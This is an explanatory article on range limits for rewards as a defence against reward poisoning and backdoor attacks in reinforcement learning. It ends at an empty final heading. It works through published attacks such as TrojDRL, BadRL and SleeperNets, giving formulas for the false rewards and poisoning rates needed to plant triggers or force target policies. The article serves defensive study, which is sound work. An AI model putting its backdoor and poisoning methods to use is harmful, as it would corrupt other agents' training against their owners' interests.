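# Limiting the size of rewards as a defence against reward manipulation in reinforcement learning

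## What reward attackers do and what a limit on rewards is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many steps comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and recommender systems. The reward is the agent's main source of information about what its designer wants, so anyone who can falsify it can steer what the agent learns. Researchers call this attack reward poisoning.

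One simple defence is a range limit, which requires every reward used in training to lie between a minimum L and a maximum U. A training program can enforce the limit by discarding rewards outside the range or by clipping them, which means replacing each with the nearest value in the range. How well this protects training depends mostly on what else the attacker can do, as a very small task can illustrate.

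### A task with two states

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state, and a reward for each step. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. In either state, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. The natural range, meaning the lowest and highest rewards the task can produce without tampering, is therefore 0 to 1.

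The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of present and future rewards. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

The best policy in the example is to always stay, which gives Q(A, stay) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving once and then always staying gives Q(A, move) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each value is the sum of the immediate reward and the continuation value, which is the discounted sum of rewards expected after the current step. The continuation value is 9 for both actions, so the immediate reward accounts for the whole difference. In longer tasks the continuation values usually differ as well, sometimes by far more than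 any single reward.

A bandit is the one-step case of reinforcement learning. The agent picks an action, collects a reward and faces the same choice again. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) describes it as a Markov decision process with a single state, where the agent's actions don't change the rewards available later. Because only immediate rewards matter, bandits are much easier to analyse than longer tasks, and researchers worked out poisoning attacks on them first.

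An attacker might want the agent to move at every step. The agent learns from four stored records, one for each pair of state and action. Ma and colleagues computed the smallest change to the rewards that would make moving better than staying by a margin of 1. The change swaps the two rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1, and the agent learns to move. Every false reward lies within the natural range of 0 to 1, so a limit set at that range would not alter any of them.

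They also tried a harmless change to the same data, called reward shaping, which speeds up learning by adjusting rewards without changing the best policy. In this task, shaping lowers all four rewards by 1. The attack changes the same number of rewards by the same amount. A range limit would reject the rewards of −1 that shaping produces but would miss the attack, because its rewards stay within the normal range.

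### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to replace the agent's policy with one of their own, called the target policy. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1, so an agent trained on the true rewards walks right. The attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall when it is in the left-most state. A target policy need not cover every state, and in many applications the attacker cares about only a few. Other attackers have no particular policy in mind and want the agent to collect as little reward as possible. *COPA* (2022), a work on certified defences against poisoning, mentions this aim in its review of earlier attacks.

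A backdoor is meant to go unnoticed, whereas an agent that walks into walls is likely to attract attention. The trained agent does its job properly until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in what it observes, and then it takes the attacker's action regardless of the consequences. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a backdoor in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, using a small wheeled robot that had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. It crossed safely unless the trigger was present, in which case it accelerated and crashed.

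Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is how often the trained agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present. The benign return is the total reward the poisoned agent earns on its intended task when there is no trigger. The attacker needs both to be high, because a victim who sees that the agent performs poorly on its intended task will probably not deploy it.

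Both aims involve changing what the agent learns. Other attacks leave the learned policy unchanged and alter the trained agent's inputs, for instance by changing a few pixels of a video game frame so that the agent picks the wrong move. A limit on training rewards does not affect these attacks.

### What the attacker can reach, and when

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on reinforcement learning systems: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For someone choosing a defence against poisoning, it matters more who could plausibly alter each target, and at what point in training, than what the targets are.

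Rewards are most exposed where they come from the public. A recommender system may learn from clicks, purchases or the time a user spends on a page, and a conversational program from the sentiment of replies. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who answers a chatbot's compliment with anger, which the system records as a negative reward. Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. Tay shows what hostile feedback can do, but it is weaker evidence of a calculated attack on a reward signal. A range limit adds very little in these settings, because an attacker who uses the ordinary feedback channel can only send values that the channel already carries. A fake click, for example, produces the same reward as a real one. The limit starts to matter when someone can write arbitrary numbers, for instance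 by intercepting the link between the environment and the learner.

An attacker can also change rewards before training begins if a team trains from logged data and the attacker can edit the logs, which another company may have collected or may host. The two-state example uses this setting. Zhang and colleagues consider it easier for the attacker, who has all the data at once, than a live system, where the attacker must falsify each reward as it arrives.

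An attacker can tamper with actions in two ways. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who sits between the agent and its environment and changes the action before it is carried out. The agent then credits the result to the action it chose. Their example is a fleet of anti-poaching drones, where poachers would have an obvious motive to interfere with both the commands and the reward feedback. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the attacker edit the recorded action after an episode has finished, so the training data contains an action that never took place.

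The same attacker also edits stored observations to insert the trigger. Such access would typically require malicious software on the training machine that can reach the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which many agents learn.

Finally, the attacker may be the simulator's developer. Much robotics training takes place in simulated worlds that the trainer downloads or rents from a cloud provider, and a dishonest developer could alter how those worlds respond to actions. Such a developer often does not control the rewards. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two widely used robotics simulators, receive actions and return states, and the trainer's own code computes the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues designed their 2026 attack for a developer who can neither change nor see the rewards. Other simulators do supply the reward, and their developers could falsify it directly.

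It is not settled how much more access an attacker needs to edit stored data than to interfere during interaction. In 2025 Rathbun and colleagues held that both require the same level of access to the training process. In 2026 Rathbun and colleagues described editing the replay buffer as more invasive, since it often requires access to the machine's memory. The later view seems right for outsiders such as simulator developers, but the distinction probably matters little for an insider or for malware already on the machine.

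### Measuring the attacker's effort

Theoretical work mostly counts contamination, the summed absolute difference between true and falsified rewards:

C = Σₜ |rₜ − r̂ₜ|

where rₜ is the true reward at step t and r̂ₜ is the one the agent receives. In the two-state attack four rewards change by 1 each, so C = 4. Experiments on backdoors more often report the poisoning rate β, the share of training steps the attacker alters. Attackers prefer it low. A higher rate tends to raise the attack success rate, but it leaves the agent fewer clean steps on which to learn its honest task, so the benign return may fall.

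The two measures can differ widely. Changing one reward from 0 to 100 produces the same contamination as changing a thousand rewards by 0.1, but the second attack alters a thousand times as many steps. Ma and colleagues made many small changes of this kind when they poisoned the rewards in 400 stored steps from a simulated vehicle, so that it drove to the attacker's destination instead of its own. They measured the size of the attack as the square root of the summed squared changes, which was 0.73. The same formula gives 112.94 for the original rewards. The average change was less than 0.04 per reward, while a typical original reward had a magnitude between 5 and 6. A range check would catch almost none of these changes, even though the attacker could alter every record.

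On a live system, the attacker does not have to keep falsifying rewards at the same rate, because a well-designed attack changes rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy, and this happens less often as the agent learns to follow that policy. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a vulnerable task on this. It defines a task as attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly all of its T training episodes with a total contamination that grows more slowly than T. In a task that resists attack, the total contamination has to grow in proportion to T.

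### Three limits that are easy to confuse

A range limit restricts the value of each reward the agent sees. Papers on reward poisoning often assume a limit on how far the attacker may move any one reward from its true value instead. Zhang and colleagues write this as |δₜ| ≤ Δ, where δₜ is the amount added to the reward at step t. Other papers limit the total contamination C. In relating their results to those of Zhang and colleagues, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that their own main condition restricts the size of the poisoned reward, while the older one restricts the change.

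A trainer can check a range limit using only the reward that has just arrived. Checking a limit on changes, or on contamination, means comparing each reward with the true one, and a trainer who had the true reward would use it instead. These two limits are therefore assumptions about the attacker, and a trainer can act on them only with a second, trusted source of rewards. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such source: occasional verified rewards, obtained through a secure channel or an audit. So a theorem that proves an agent safe whenever Δ is small enough does not show that a range limit of similar width makes it safe.

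If honest rewards lie between L and U and the trainer enforces that range, no reward can change by more than U − L. How far an attacker can move a reward also depends on its true value. With a range of 0 to 1, an attacker can lower a true reward of 1 to 0 but cannot raise it. An attacker who alters a share β of N training steps can therefore cause a contamination of at most βN(U − L). For a million steps, a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a range of 0 to 1, that is 5,000. Without the range limit, the same 5,000 altered steps could cause any amount of contamination.

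The limits have different effects in the two-state task. To make the agent move in both states, the attacker has to make the two rewards for moving add up to more than the two for staying. The true rewards add up to 0 for moving and 2 for staying, so the changes must total more than 2. An attacker limited to a contamination of 2 therefore fails, as does one who can change each of the four rewards by at most 0.5. The range limit of 0 to 1 does not prevent the attack, as the swapped rewards showed.

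The range limit can stop an attacker with a smaller goal and less access. Suppose the attacker only wants the agent to leave state A and can falsify only the record for moving out of A. The agent would collect the false reward once and then settle in B, where the continuation value is 9. Staying in A is worth 10, so the false reward would have to exceed 1, which the range limit forbids. But if the attacker can instead falsify the record for staying in A, any value below 0.9 will make the agent leave, because it would receive the reduced reward at every step it stayed. The outcome depends on which record the attacker can reach, since the limit and the number of falsified records are the same in both cases.

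Many trainers already limit the range of rewards, though not as a defence. Training programs commonly clip or normalise rewards to keep learning numerically stable, and Rathbun and colleagues note that this can in effect erase the oversized rewards that earlier backdoor attacks relied on. However, a range chosen for stability may be wider than the task's natural range, and it does not restrict which records an attacker can reach.

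## Work out how large a false reward the attack needs

The simplest agent to attack is one that compares averages. Suppose a bandit agent has 10,000 stored rewards for its favourite action, with a mean of 0.8, and another action has a mean just above 0.5. To make the agent switch, an attacker has to bring the first mean down to 0.5, which means lowering the sum of the 10,000 rewards from 8,000 to 5,000. Without a range limit, a single false reward of about −3,000 is enough.

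A limit of 0 to 1 makes this much harder, because a false reward of 0 takes away only what the true reward was worth. If every true reward is close to 0.8, or if the attacker picks records at random, the attack needs 3,000/0.8 = 3,750 false rewards. The number falls to 3,000 if the true rewards are all 0 or 1 and the attacker can pick out the 1s. More generally, lowering the mean of N rewards from μ to μ − d takes about

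n = Nd / (μ − L)

false rewards at randomly chosen records, and never fewer than Nd/(U − L).

With a wider limit of −10 to 10, the same attack needs only 278 false rewards. The number also depends on whether the attacker wants to raise or lower the mean. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 is a smaller change than lowering it to 0.5, but within a range of 0 to 1 it takes 5,000 false rewards, because each one adds only 0.2 on average.

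When rewards are averaged, limiting their size makes the attack depend on how many records the attacker can alter rather than how large a false reward they can enter. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can alter 1% of the records can move the mean by at most 0.01, but the limit barely constrains someone who can edit the whole log.

Backdoor attackers often alter far less than 1% of training steps, but a trigger lets them control nearly all the rewards the agent receives in the states that contain it. The honest task rarely or never produces an observation with the trigger, so there are few or no honest rewards to outweigh. The attacker can set the immediate reward in these states to anything within the allowed range, but the continuation value remains an obstacle.

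### An action that ends the episode

In 2025 Rathbun and colleagues used a very small task to show how large this obstacle can be. The agent begins in a state called Start, where it can either move to a state called Prosper and earn a reward of 1 at every step forever, or end the episode with no reward. The natural range of rewards is 0 to 1. The attacker wants the agent to end the episode whenever it sees the trigger.

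Going to Prosper gives a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so its discounted return is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. If the attacker can falsify only the reward in the triggered Start state, the reward for ending the episode from that state must be more than 99, but the range limit allows at most 1. The attacker also can't lower the first reward for going to Prosper, because it is already 0, the lowest value in the range.

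The false reward the attack needs depends heavily on the discount factor. It would have to exceed 9 at γ = 0.9 and 999 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.5, the largest reward in the allowed range makes the two actions tie, and at lower values of γ a false reward within the range is enough. The threshold also depends on how much the agent stands to lose. At γ = 0.99, it would drop from 99 to about 39 if Prosper lasted only 50 steps, and to about 10 if Prosper lasted for ever but paid 1 on only one step in ten.

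Rathbun and colleagues showed that overriding the agent's choice during training does not change the required reward. The agent tries the target action more often, but the episode still ends, so the action is still worth at most 1. Editing the stored action afterwards does change the required reward, because the target action can then appear in the data to have earned the 99 that actually followed the other action.

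### The general condition

The same reasoning works for any task. Let a⁺ be the target action and a the agent's best alternative in a triggered state. Write V(s) for the value of a state, meaning the expected return from there on. If a⁺ leads to state s⁺ and a leads to state s′, their continuation values are γV(s⁺) and γV(s′). (Where chance decides the next state, V stands for the average over the possible ones.)

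The attacker does best by paying U for the target action and L for everything else. The agent then prefers the target action if

U + γV(s⁺) > L + γV(s′)

which rearranges to

U − L > γ[V(s′) − V(s⁺)]

The width of the range must exceed the gap between the two continuation values. In the Prosper example, the width is 1 and the gap is 99.

The condition assumes that the attacker controls the rewards for all actions in the triggered state but no rewards elsewhere. It is stricter for an attacker who can falsify only the reward for a⁺, because the true reward for a replaces L on the right-hand side. It no longer applies if the attacker can falsify rewards in every state, because the attacker can then change the values V.

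Rescaling the rewards gives no protection, since multiplying them all by a constant scales both sides by the same factor. If the honest rewards lie between L and U, the gap can't exceed γ(U − L)/(1 − γ). With γ below 0.5, this bound is less than U − L, so the range limit can't stop an attacker who controls every reward in the triggered state. With γ = 0.99, the gap can be up to 99 times U − L.

Most decisions are far below that maximum. In Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, Rathbun and colleagues point out that the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. The gap between moving and standing still is then close to zero, so a small false reward is enough. In Frogger, by contrast, where the player guides a frog through traffic, moving down at the wrong moment can end the game.

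### False rewards of a fixed size

The earliest backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, involved no calculation of continuation values. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, paid the agent a fixed amount for the target action and charged it the same amount for any other:

r̂ = +c if the agent takes a⁺, and −c otherwise

with c = 1. They tested this on six games for the Atari 2600 console, a common test bed for reinforcement learning. At regular intervals during training they placed a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of the screen and replaced the reward. In the stronger version, the attacker also overrode the agent's action, alternating between the target action and some other one. In the weaker version, the attacker left the action alone and set the reward according to whatever the agent had chosen.

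The penalty matters because Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic algorithm, which reinforces an action according to its advantage, the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds the average value of the state. If every triggered step gave a reward of 1, the agent would learn that triggered states are valuable, but no single action would stand out. A reward of −1 for the other actions keeps the average low and gives the target action a clear advantage. In the games they tested, the poisoned agents chose the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. Some of these attacks altered only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

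Clipping rewards to the usual Atari range of −1 to 1 would have changed nothing, because these false rewards already lay within it and Kiourti and colleagues had normalised the games' own rewards to the same range. They kept the false rewards within it to make the attack harder to notice.

Whether the rewards also lay within the natural range depends on the game. In Pong the player loses 1 for each point conceded, so a reward of −1 is normal. Rathbun and colleagues give the range for Q*bert as 0 to 1, so a reward of −1 would fall outside it. Clipping Q*bert's rewards to this natural range, rather than to −1 to 1, halves the largest difference the attacker can create between rewards, from 2 to 1.

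A later attack used rewards that were more modest still. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), set c to the smallest positive reward that each game gives, so as to disturb the reward signal as little as possible. They were also more selective about which steps to alter. For each state they calculated an attack value:

Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, a⁺)

where Q* is the action value under the best policy, which they estimated by running a simulator of the task. The attack altered only steps where this value was high compared with those seen so far, since those are the states in which the target action does the most damage. It poisoned 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps, and Cui and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 100% in all four Atari games they tried.

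This result is surprising given the condition above. The attack value is the gap in continuation values plus the difference between the two true immediate rewards, so *BadRL* places very small false rewards in the states where an attacker should need the largest ones. This probably works because a neural network doesn't learn an exact value for each state. In the main version of the attack, the attacker could also override actions. Cui and colleagues tuned the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the game would push the network's parameters in similar directions. *TooBadRL* (2025) tunes the trigger further, optimising when to insert it, which parts of the observation to change and what values to use. Better triggers may make up for a small reward, so a trainer can't rely on the condition to rule out attacks on neural networks.

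### Why no fixed size works for every task

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) constructs two small tasks in which attacks with fixed rewards fail. In one, the agent doesn't learn the backdoor, and in the other, the attack worsens the agent's performance on its intended task.

The task in which the backdoor fails resembles the Prosper example. In the triggered state, the agent can take the target action, which gives a reward of c and nothing afterwards, or it can survive, which gives −c at first and c at every later step. The return from surviving is therefore −c + cγ/(1 − γ), which is 98c at γ = 0.99, compared with c for the target action. Rathbun and colleagues state that the attack fails when γ is above 1/2, but their sum omits one step of discounting on the later rewards, and including it raises the threshold to 2/3. The attack on this task fails under either threshold at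 the discount factors near 1 that trainers commonly use.

The honest rewards in this task equal c, so the proof shows only that for every c there is some task where the attack fails. In any one task, the attacker may well succeed by choosing a larger c. But in some tasks no c is large enough, because the trigger can appear again later and reward the agent each time.

In the Prosper example, suppose the attacker ignores the range limit and gives a reward of c for the target action and −c for the alternative. If the trigger appears only in Start, 2c must exceed 99, so any c above 49.5 works. Suppose the trigger also appears in a share β of the steps in Prosper, where the agent can collect c without ending the episode. Then c must exceed about 97 when β = 1% and about 4,850 when β = 2%. If β is above roughly 2.02%, no value of c works, because raising c increases the appeal of staying in Prosper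 at least as fast as the appeal of leaving.

In the task where the attack lowers the agent's normal performance, a fast path and a slow path lead to the same finish, and the slow path takes one more step. Finishing gives a reward of c, and an agent trained on true rewards takes the fast path because discounting makes a later reward worth less. During the attack, the trigger appears in a fraction β of steps and the agent receives c each time, so the extra step adds an expected reward of βc. The slow path is then better when γ > 1 − β, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent does better on the slow path if the poisoning rate β is above 1%.

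If finishing gives a reward of 1 instead of c, the slow path has the higher return when βc > 1 − γ. A large false reward can therefore do this damage at a low poisoning rate. With c = 5 and γ = 0.99, any rate above 0.2% is enough. The attacker may need a large c for the backdoor to work but a small c for the agent to keep doing its job properly.

Rathbun and colleagues may have seen this conflict when they used the weaker version of *TrojDRL* against an agent driving a simulated racing car. The target action was to turn right. With c = 5, the attack success rate was 18% and the benign return was 96% of an unpoisoned agent's. With c = 10, the success rate rose to 73% but the benign return fell to 27%. These figures are imprecise because they are averages over only three training runs, which varied a great deal.

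### Rewards that cancel the continuation value

*SleeperNets* avoids the problem by calculating a different false reward for each triggered step:

r̂ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The term 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise, and s′ is now the state that followed whichever action it took. The second term subtracts the continuation value, which cancels the continuation value included in the agent's return. This leaves 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, so later rewards give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

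In the Prosper example, the target action is ending the episode. It has no continuation value, so the attack gives it a reward of 1. Going to Prosper has a continuation value of 99, so the attack gives it a reward of −99, which brings its total to 0. The target action's total is therefore higher by 1, as it would be in any other task.

The attack also falsifies the reward just before each triggered step, by adding γ times the difference between the value of the clean state and that of the triggered one. Suppose an earlier step led to Start. The clean version of Start is worth 99 and the triggered version 1, so the attack adds 0.99 × 98, or about 97, to the earlier step's reward. This compensates the agent for reaching a triggered state, so it learns neither to seek nor to avoid such states. The agent in the two-path task would return to the fast path. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if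 the attacker knows the values exactly, the best policy on the poisoned data always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is also the best policy for the honest task.

Both kinds of false reward can lie far outside the natural range. Clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 would turn the −99 into 0 and the added 97 into at most 1. The target action would then earn 1 and the alternative 0. A fixed attack leaves the same rewards after clipping, and going to Prosper would again be worth 99.

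An attacker can't observe V directly, so the working version of *SleeperNets* estimates it. The attacker waits until an episode has finished and adds up the discounted rewards that the agent actually collected after each step. The false reward becomes

r̂ = ±c − αγV̂(s′)

where V̂ is the estimate, the sign of c is positive for the target action and negative otherwise, and α sets how much of the continuation value to cancel. With α = 0 the false reward in the triggered step has a fixed size. With α = 1 the attack cancels the whole estimate.

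Varying α while holding c constant tests fairly directly whether the continuation value is what makes the attack fail. In the car-racing task with c = 10, the attack success rate was 22% at α = 0, 74% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1. With c = 5, it rose from 23% to 97%. In Breakout and in a robot-navigation task called Safety Car, the attack reached 100% even with α = 0, which suggests that there was little continuation value to overcome. Each figure also comes from only three runs, but the difference in the racing task is large.

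Rathbun and colleagues regard the size of these rewards as the main limitation of their attack. Under the formula, the false rewards can grow arbitrarily large, and they acknowledge that a victim who looks for outliers may find them.

### How large the false rewards were in experiments

For each of six tasks, Rathbun and colleagues looked for the smallest c at which fixed-size attacks had some success and the largest c that did not seriously damage the agent's honest performance. The table shows how the version of *TrojDRL* that does not change actions performed at those two values, with no range limit.

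| Task | Smaller c | Attack success rate | Larger c | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin trading | 0.05 | 93% | 0.1 | 98% |
| Safety Car | 0.5 | 72% | 1 | 87% |
| Breakout | 1 | 99% | 5 | 100% |
| Q*bert | 1 | 88% | 5 | 98% |
| Car racing | 5 | 18% | 10 | 73% |
| Highway merging | 30 | 17% | 40 | 57% |

The sizes partly reflect the scale of rewards in each task, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the two extremes fit the idea that the false reward has to offset the consequences of the target action. In the trading task, the attacker wants the agent to bet everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin. The agent can reverse the bet the next day, so it risks only one day's price change. In the highway task, the attacker wants the agent to merge right, which at the wrong moment can cause a crash and end the episode.

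The highway results also suggest that an attacker may need a much larger false reward than the condition implies. In the 2025 experiments, agents earned about 15 per episode on this task, and its rewards are never negative, so the gap between two continuation values should be no more than about 15. A c of 30 creates a difference of 60 between the actions. If both sets of experiments used the same reward scale, that is four times what should have been necessary, yet the attack succeeded only 17% of the time. The agent may have had too few examples to learn from, as it saw the trigger in only 0.5% of training steps.

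In 2025 Rathbun and colleagues found that unrestricted *SleeperNets* and *TrojDRL* attacks on Q*bert between them produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5, while the game's own rewards range from 0 to 1. The original *TrojDRL*, with its c of 1, could not have produced values that large. A check for rewards outside the natural range would catch these false rewards without rejecting any genuine ones, and both attacks did much worse once the researchers confined their rewards to that range.

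However, the attacker did not always need such large rewards. In the 2024 experiments, *TrojDRL* reached 88% on Q*bert with c = 1. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, as Atari programs commonly do, would not have changed any of the false rewards in that attack.

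## Test whether the range rules the attack out

An attack succeeds if the target policy earns more than every alternative on the rewards the agent receives, because an agent that learns accurately will then eventually adopt it. A range limit rules the attack out if no false rewards between L and U can make the target policy earn the most. This depends mainly on which rewards the attacker can falsify, and a trainer who knows that can often check with a short calculation.

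### Every reward

An attacker who controls every reward throughout training can give the agent U whenever it takes the target action and L whenever it takes any other. In a task that never ends, the target policy then gets a return of U/(1 − γ), the highest the range allows, and each departure from it lowers the reward for that step by U − L. This holds for any target policy and any range, however narrow. If rewards must lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the agent gets 0.51 for the target action and 0.49 for the others, with no noise to hide the difference. The swapped rewards in the two-state task were an attack of this kind.

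There is a partial exception when the agent can end the episode, because ending early means collecting fewer rewards. Suppose the range is 0.5 to 1, γ is 0.99 and the attacker wants the agent to quit at once. Quitting earns at most 1, while carrying on earns at least 0.5 per step, a return of at least 50. The range rules this attack out, but only because its minimum is well above 0. If the range is 0 to 1, the attacker can make the agent quit by setting the reward to 0 for carrying on and 1 for quitting.

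### Rewards for other actions only

Falsifying every reward on a live system takes a lot of manipulation, because the attacker has to keep altering the rewards for target actions even after the agent has learned to take them. Rangi and colleagues (2022), who study episodic tasks, therefore consider an attacker who leaves those rewards alone and falsifies a reward only when the agent does something else.

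A test for this attacker follows from the standard theory of Markov decision processes. Write V†(s) for the return that the target policy earns from state s on its true rewards. The attacker can't change this number, and the most damage they can do to the alternatives is to pay L for all of them. An agent that takes some other action once, lands in state s′ and then goes back to the target policy gets L plus the continuation value γV†(s′). The target policy is therefore best if

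L + γV†(s′) < V†(s)

for every state s and every action other than the target one. (Where chance decides the next state, V†(s′) is again an average.) Checking single departures is enough, because if no single departure pays, no combination of them does either. If the inequality fails at even one state, the range limit prevents the attacker from making the target policy best everywhere.

U does not appear in the test because this attacker does not need high rewards. Only the lower end of the range offers any protection.

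A delivery robot is five moves from its destination. The first four moves earn 0 and the last earns 1. A shortcut, which also earns 0, takes the robot from the start to the point just before the last move. The attacker wants the robot to take the long route instead. With γ = 0.9, the long route is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and the shortcut is worth 0.9, so an agent trained on the true rewards takes the shortcut. The attacker needs a false reward r for the shortcut such that r + 0.9 < 0.656, so r must be below −0.244. Limiting rewards to their natural range of 0 to 1 rules this attack out, but the common range of −1 to 1 still allows it.

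How far the lower limit can safely extend below the natural range depends on the task. At γ = 0.99, delays matter less, the long route is worth 0.961, and any false reward below about −0.029 is enough for the attack to work. A lower limit of −0.05 would therefore allow the attack. The long route is worth much less if every move before the last gives a reward of −0.1. At γ = 0.9, the false reward would then have to be below −0.588. The natural range now starts at −0.1, so it still rules the attack out by a wide margin.

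The two-state task shows that the protection a range gives depends on which rewards the attacker can change. The attacker wants the agent to move at every step. Moving always earns 0, so V† is 0 in both states, and the test becomes L < 0. With a range of 0 to 1, an attacker who can only lower the rewards for staying can at best make staying worth the same as moving. The same range gave no protection against an attacker who could also raise the rewards for moving.

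Rangi and colleagues proved that a range limit can defeat this attacker. For the proof, they constructed a task with two states, which I'll call Poor and Rich.

Each episode has two steps and no discounting. Staying earns 0.25 in Poor and 0.6 in Rich, and switching earns 1 in either state. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. An agent that starts in Poor and stays twice earns 0.5. If it switches and then stays in Rich, the attacker can reduce the reward for switching only to 0, and the agent still earns 0.6 for staying. This is 0.1 more than it earns by staying twice, so the attack would need a reward below −0.1 for switching.

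Their summary table lists reward-only attacks under bounded rewards as "Infeasible", but their theorem proves only that such attacks fail in some tasks. The attack on the delivery robot, for example, succeeds with a range of −1 to 1. A trainer therefore has to run the test on the task at hand for each harmful policy that an attacker might plausibly want. This requires an estimate of each policy's V†, which the trainer can get by, for example, running the policy in a trusted simulator.

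### Bandits

In a bandit, every action leads back to the same state, so the continuation values cancel. The test reduces to L < μ, where μ is the true mean reward of the target action. With a range of 0 to 1, an attacker can promote any action whose mean is above 0 by replacing the rewards for all other actions with 0.

Rangi and colleagues analysed this attack on bandits. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the other actions or the learning algorithm. The number of false rewards depends on the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses over T rounds by not always choosing the best action. Good bandit algorithms have regret that grows only with log T. Rangi and colleagues proved that against any of these algorithms, the expected number of false rewards also grows only with log T, and the agent still picks the target action in a fixed share of all rounds.

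UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm, picks the action with the highest score. An action's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(8 log t / N), where t is the current round and N is how often UCB has tried the action. If the attacker changes every reward for a competing action to 0, UCB tries that action again only while its bonus exceeds the target action's score, which is at least about μ, the target's mean reward. That happens at most about 8 log T / μ² times in T rounds. Over a million rounds, the attacker has to falsify roughly 440 rewards for each competing action if μ = 0.5, and about 11,000 if μ = 0.1.

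An attacker who thinks a run of zeros looks suspicious can lower the rewards by less. Rangi and colleagues showed that it is enough to subtract twice the estimated gap between an action's mean reward and the target's. But the number of false rewards then depends on that gap, and it can become very large when two actions have nearly equal mean rewards.

They also proved that an attacker can't defeat UCB with much less contamination. If the total contamination grows more slowly than log T, UCB's regret stays small relative to T. The proof relies on the range limit. As long as every reward lies between 0 and 1, UCB tries each action at least log(t/2) times by round t, for large enough t, whatever the rewards are. UCB therefore keeps trying the best action, and the attacker has to keep falsifying that action's rewards.

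Without the range limit, one false reward can make UCB abandon the best action. Suppose the attacker replaces that action's first reward with −10.6. The bonus for an action that UCB has tried once reaches only about 10.5 after a million rounds, so the action's score stays below 0 and UCB doesn't try it again in that time. With the limit, UCB tries the action at least 13 times in those million rounds, but an attacker who can falsify one reward can probably falsify 13, or even 440. The agent can recover from an attacker with no limit on contamination only if it occasionally receives verified rewards.

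### Rewards and actions together

Longer tasks are harder to attack than bandits because departing from the target policy can lead to valuable states. An attacker who can also override the agent's actions can remove this difficulty. Rangi and colleagues describe an attack in which, whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent ends up where the target action would have taken it, so the continuation values are equal and every decision works like a bandit problem.

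In the task with Poor and Rich, when the agent tries to switch out of Poor, the attacker keeps it there and gives it a reward of 0. The agent earns 0.25 over the two steps, compared with 0.5 for staying twice, so the attack succeeds while keeping every reward between 0 and 1. Overriding actions without falsifying rewards is not enough in this task. The agent earns 1.6 if the attacker lets the switch happen, and if the attacker blocks it, the agent receives the true 0.25 for staying and concludes that switching is as good as staying.

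The combined attack works against any learner whose regret grows roughly with √T, where T is now the number of episodes. The contamination and the number of overridden actions also grow roughly with √T. If training runs 100 times longer, both grow about tenfold, so the share of episodes under attack falls to about a tenth. Rangi and colleagues also showed that this rate is the best possible for an attack that has to work against every such learner, because at least one existing algorithm withstands any attack whose contamination and overrides grow more slowly.

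The proof assumes that every action has a mean reward above 0, which isn't true of many tasks. In the delivery task, the attacker could replace the shortcut with the ordinary first move and report 0, but the ordinary first move also earns 0, so the agent would see no difference between the two. A lower limit of −0.01 would be enough for the attacker to make the shortcut look worse. Even where all rewards are positive, the attack may be slow if the smallest mean reward that the target policy earns is close to 0, because the bound on the attacker's cost is inversely proportional to that reward.

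Without a range limit, the attacker doesn't need to change the agent's actions. Rangi and colleagues give a reward-only attack for this case, and its contamination also grows roughly with √T. The attack makes each false reward low enough to offset the largest difference the remaining steps could make. In an episode of 100 steps with mean rewards between 0 and 1, the reward for departing from the target policy at the first step can be around −99. A range limit would block these rewards, so the attacker would need control over actions in any task that passes the test for reward-only attacks.

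### Rewards in states the target policy never visits

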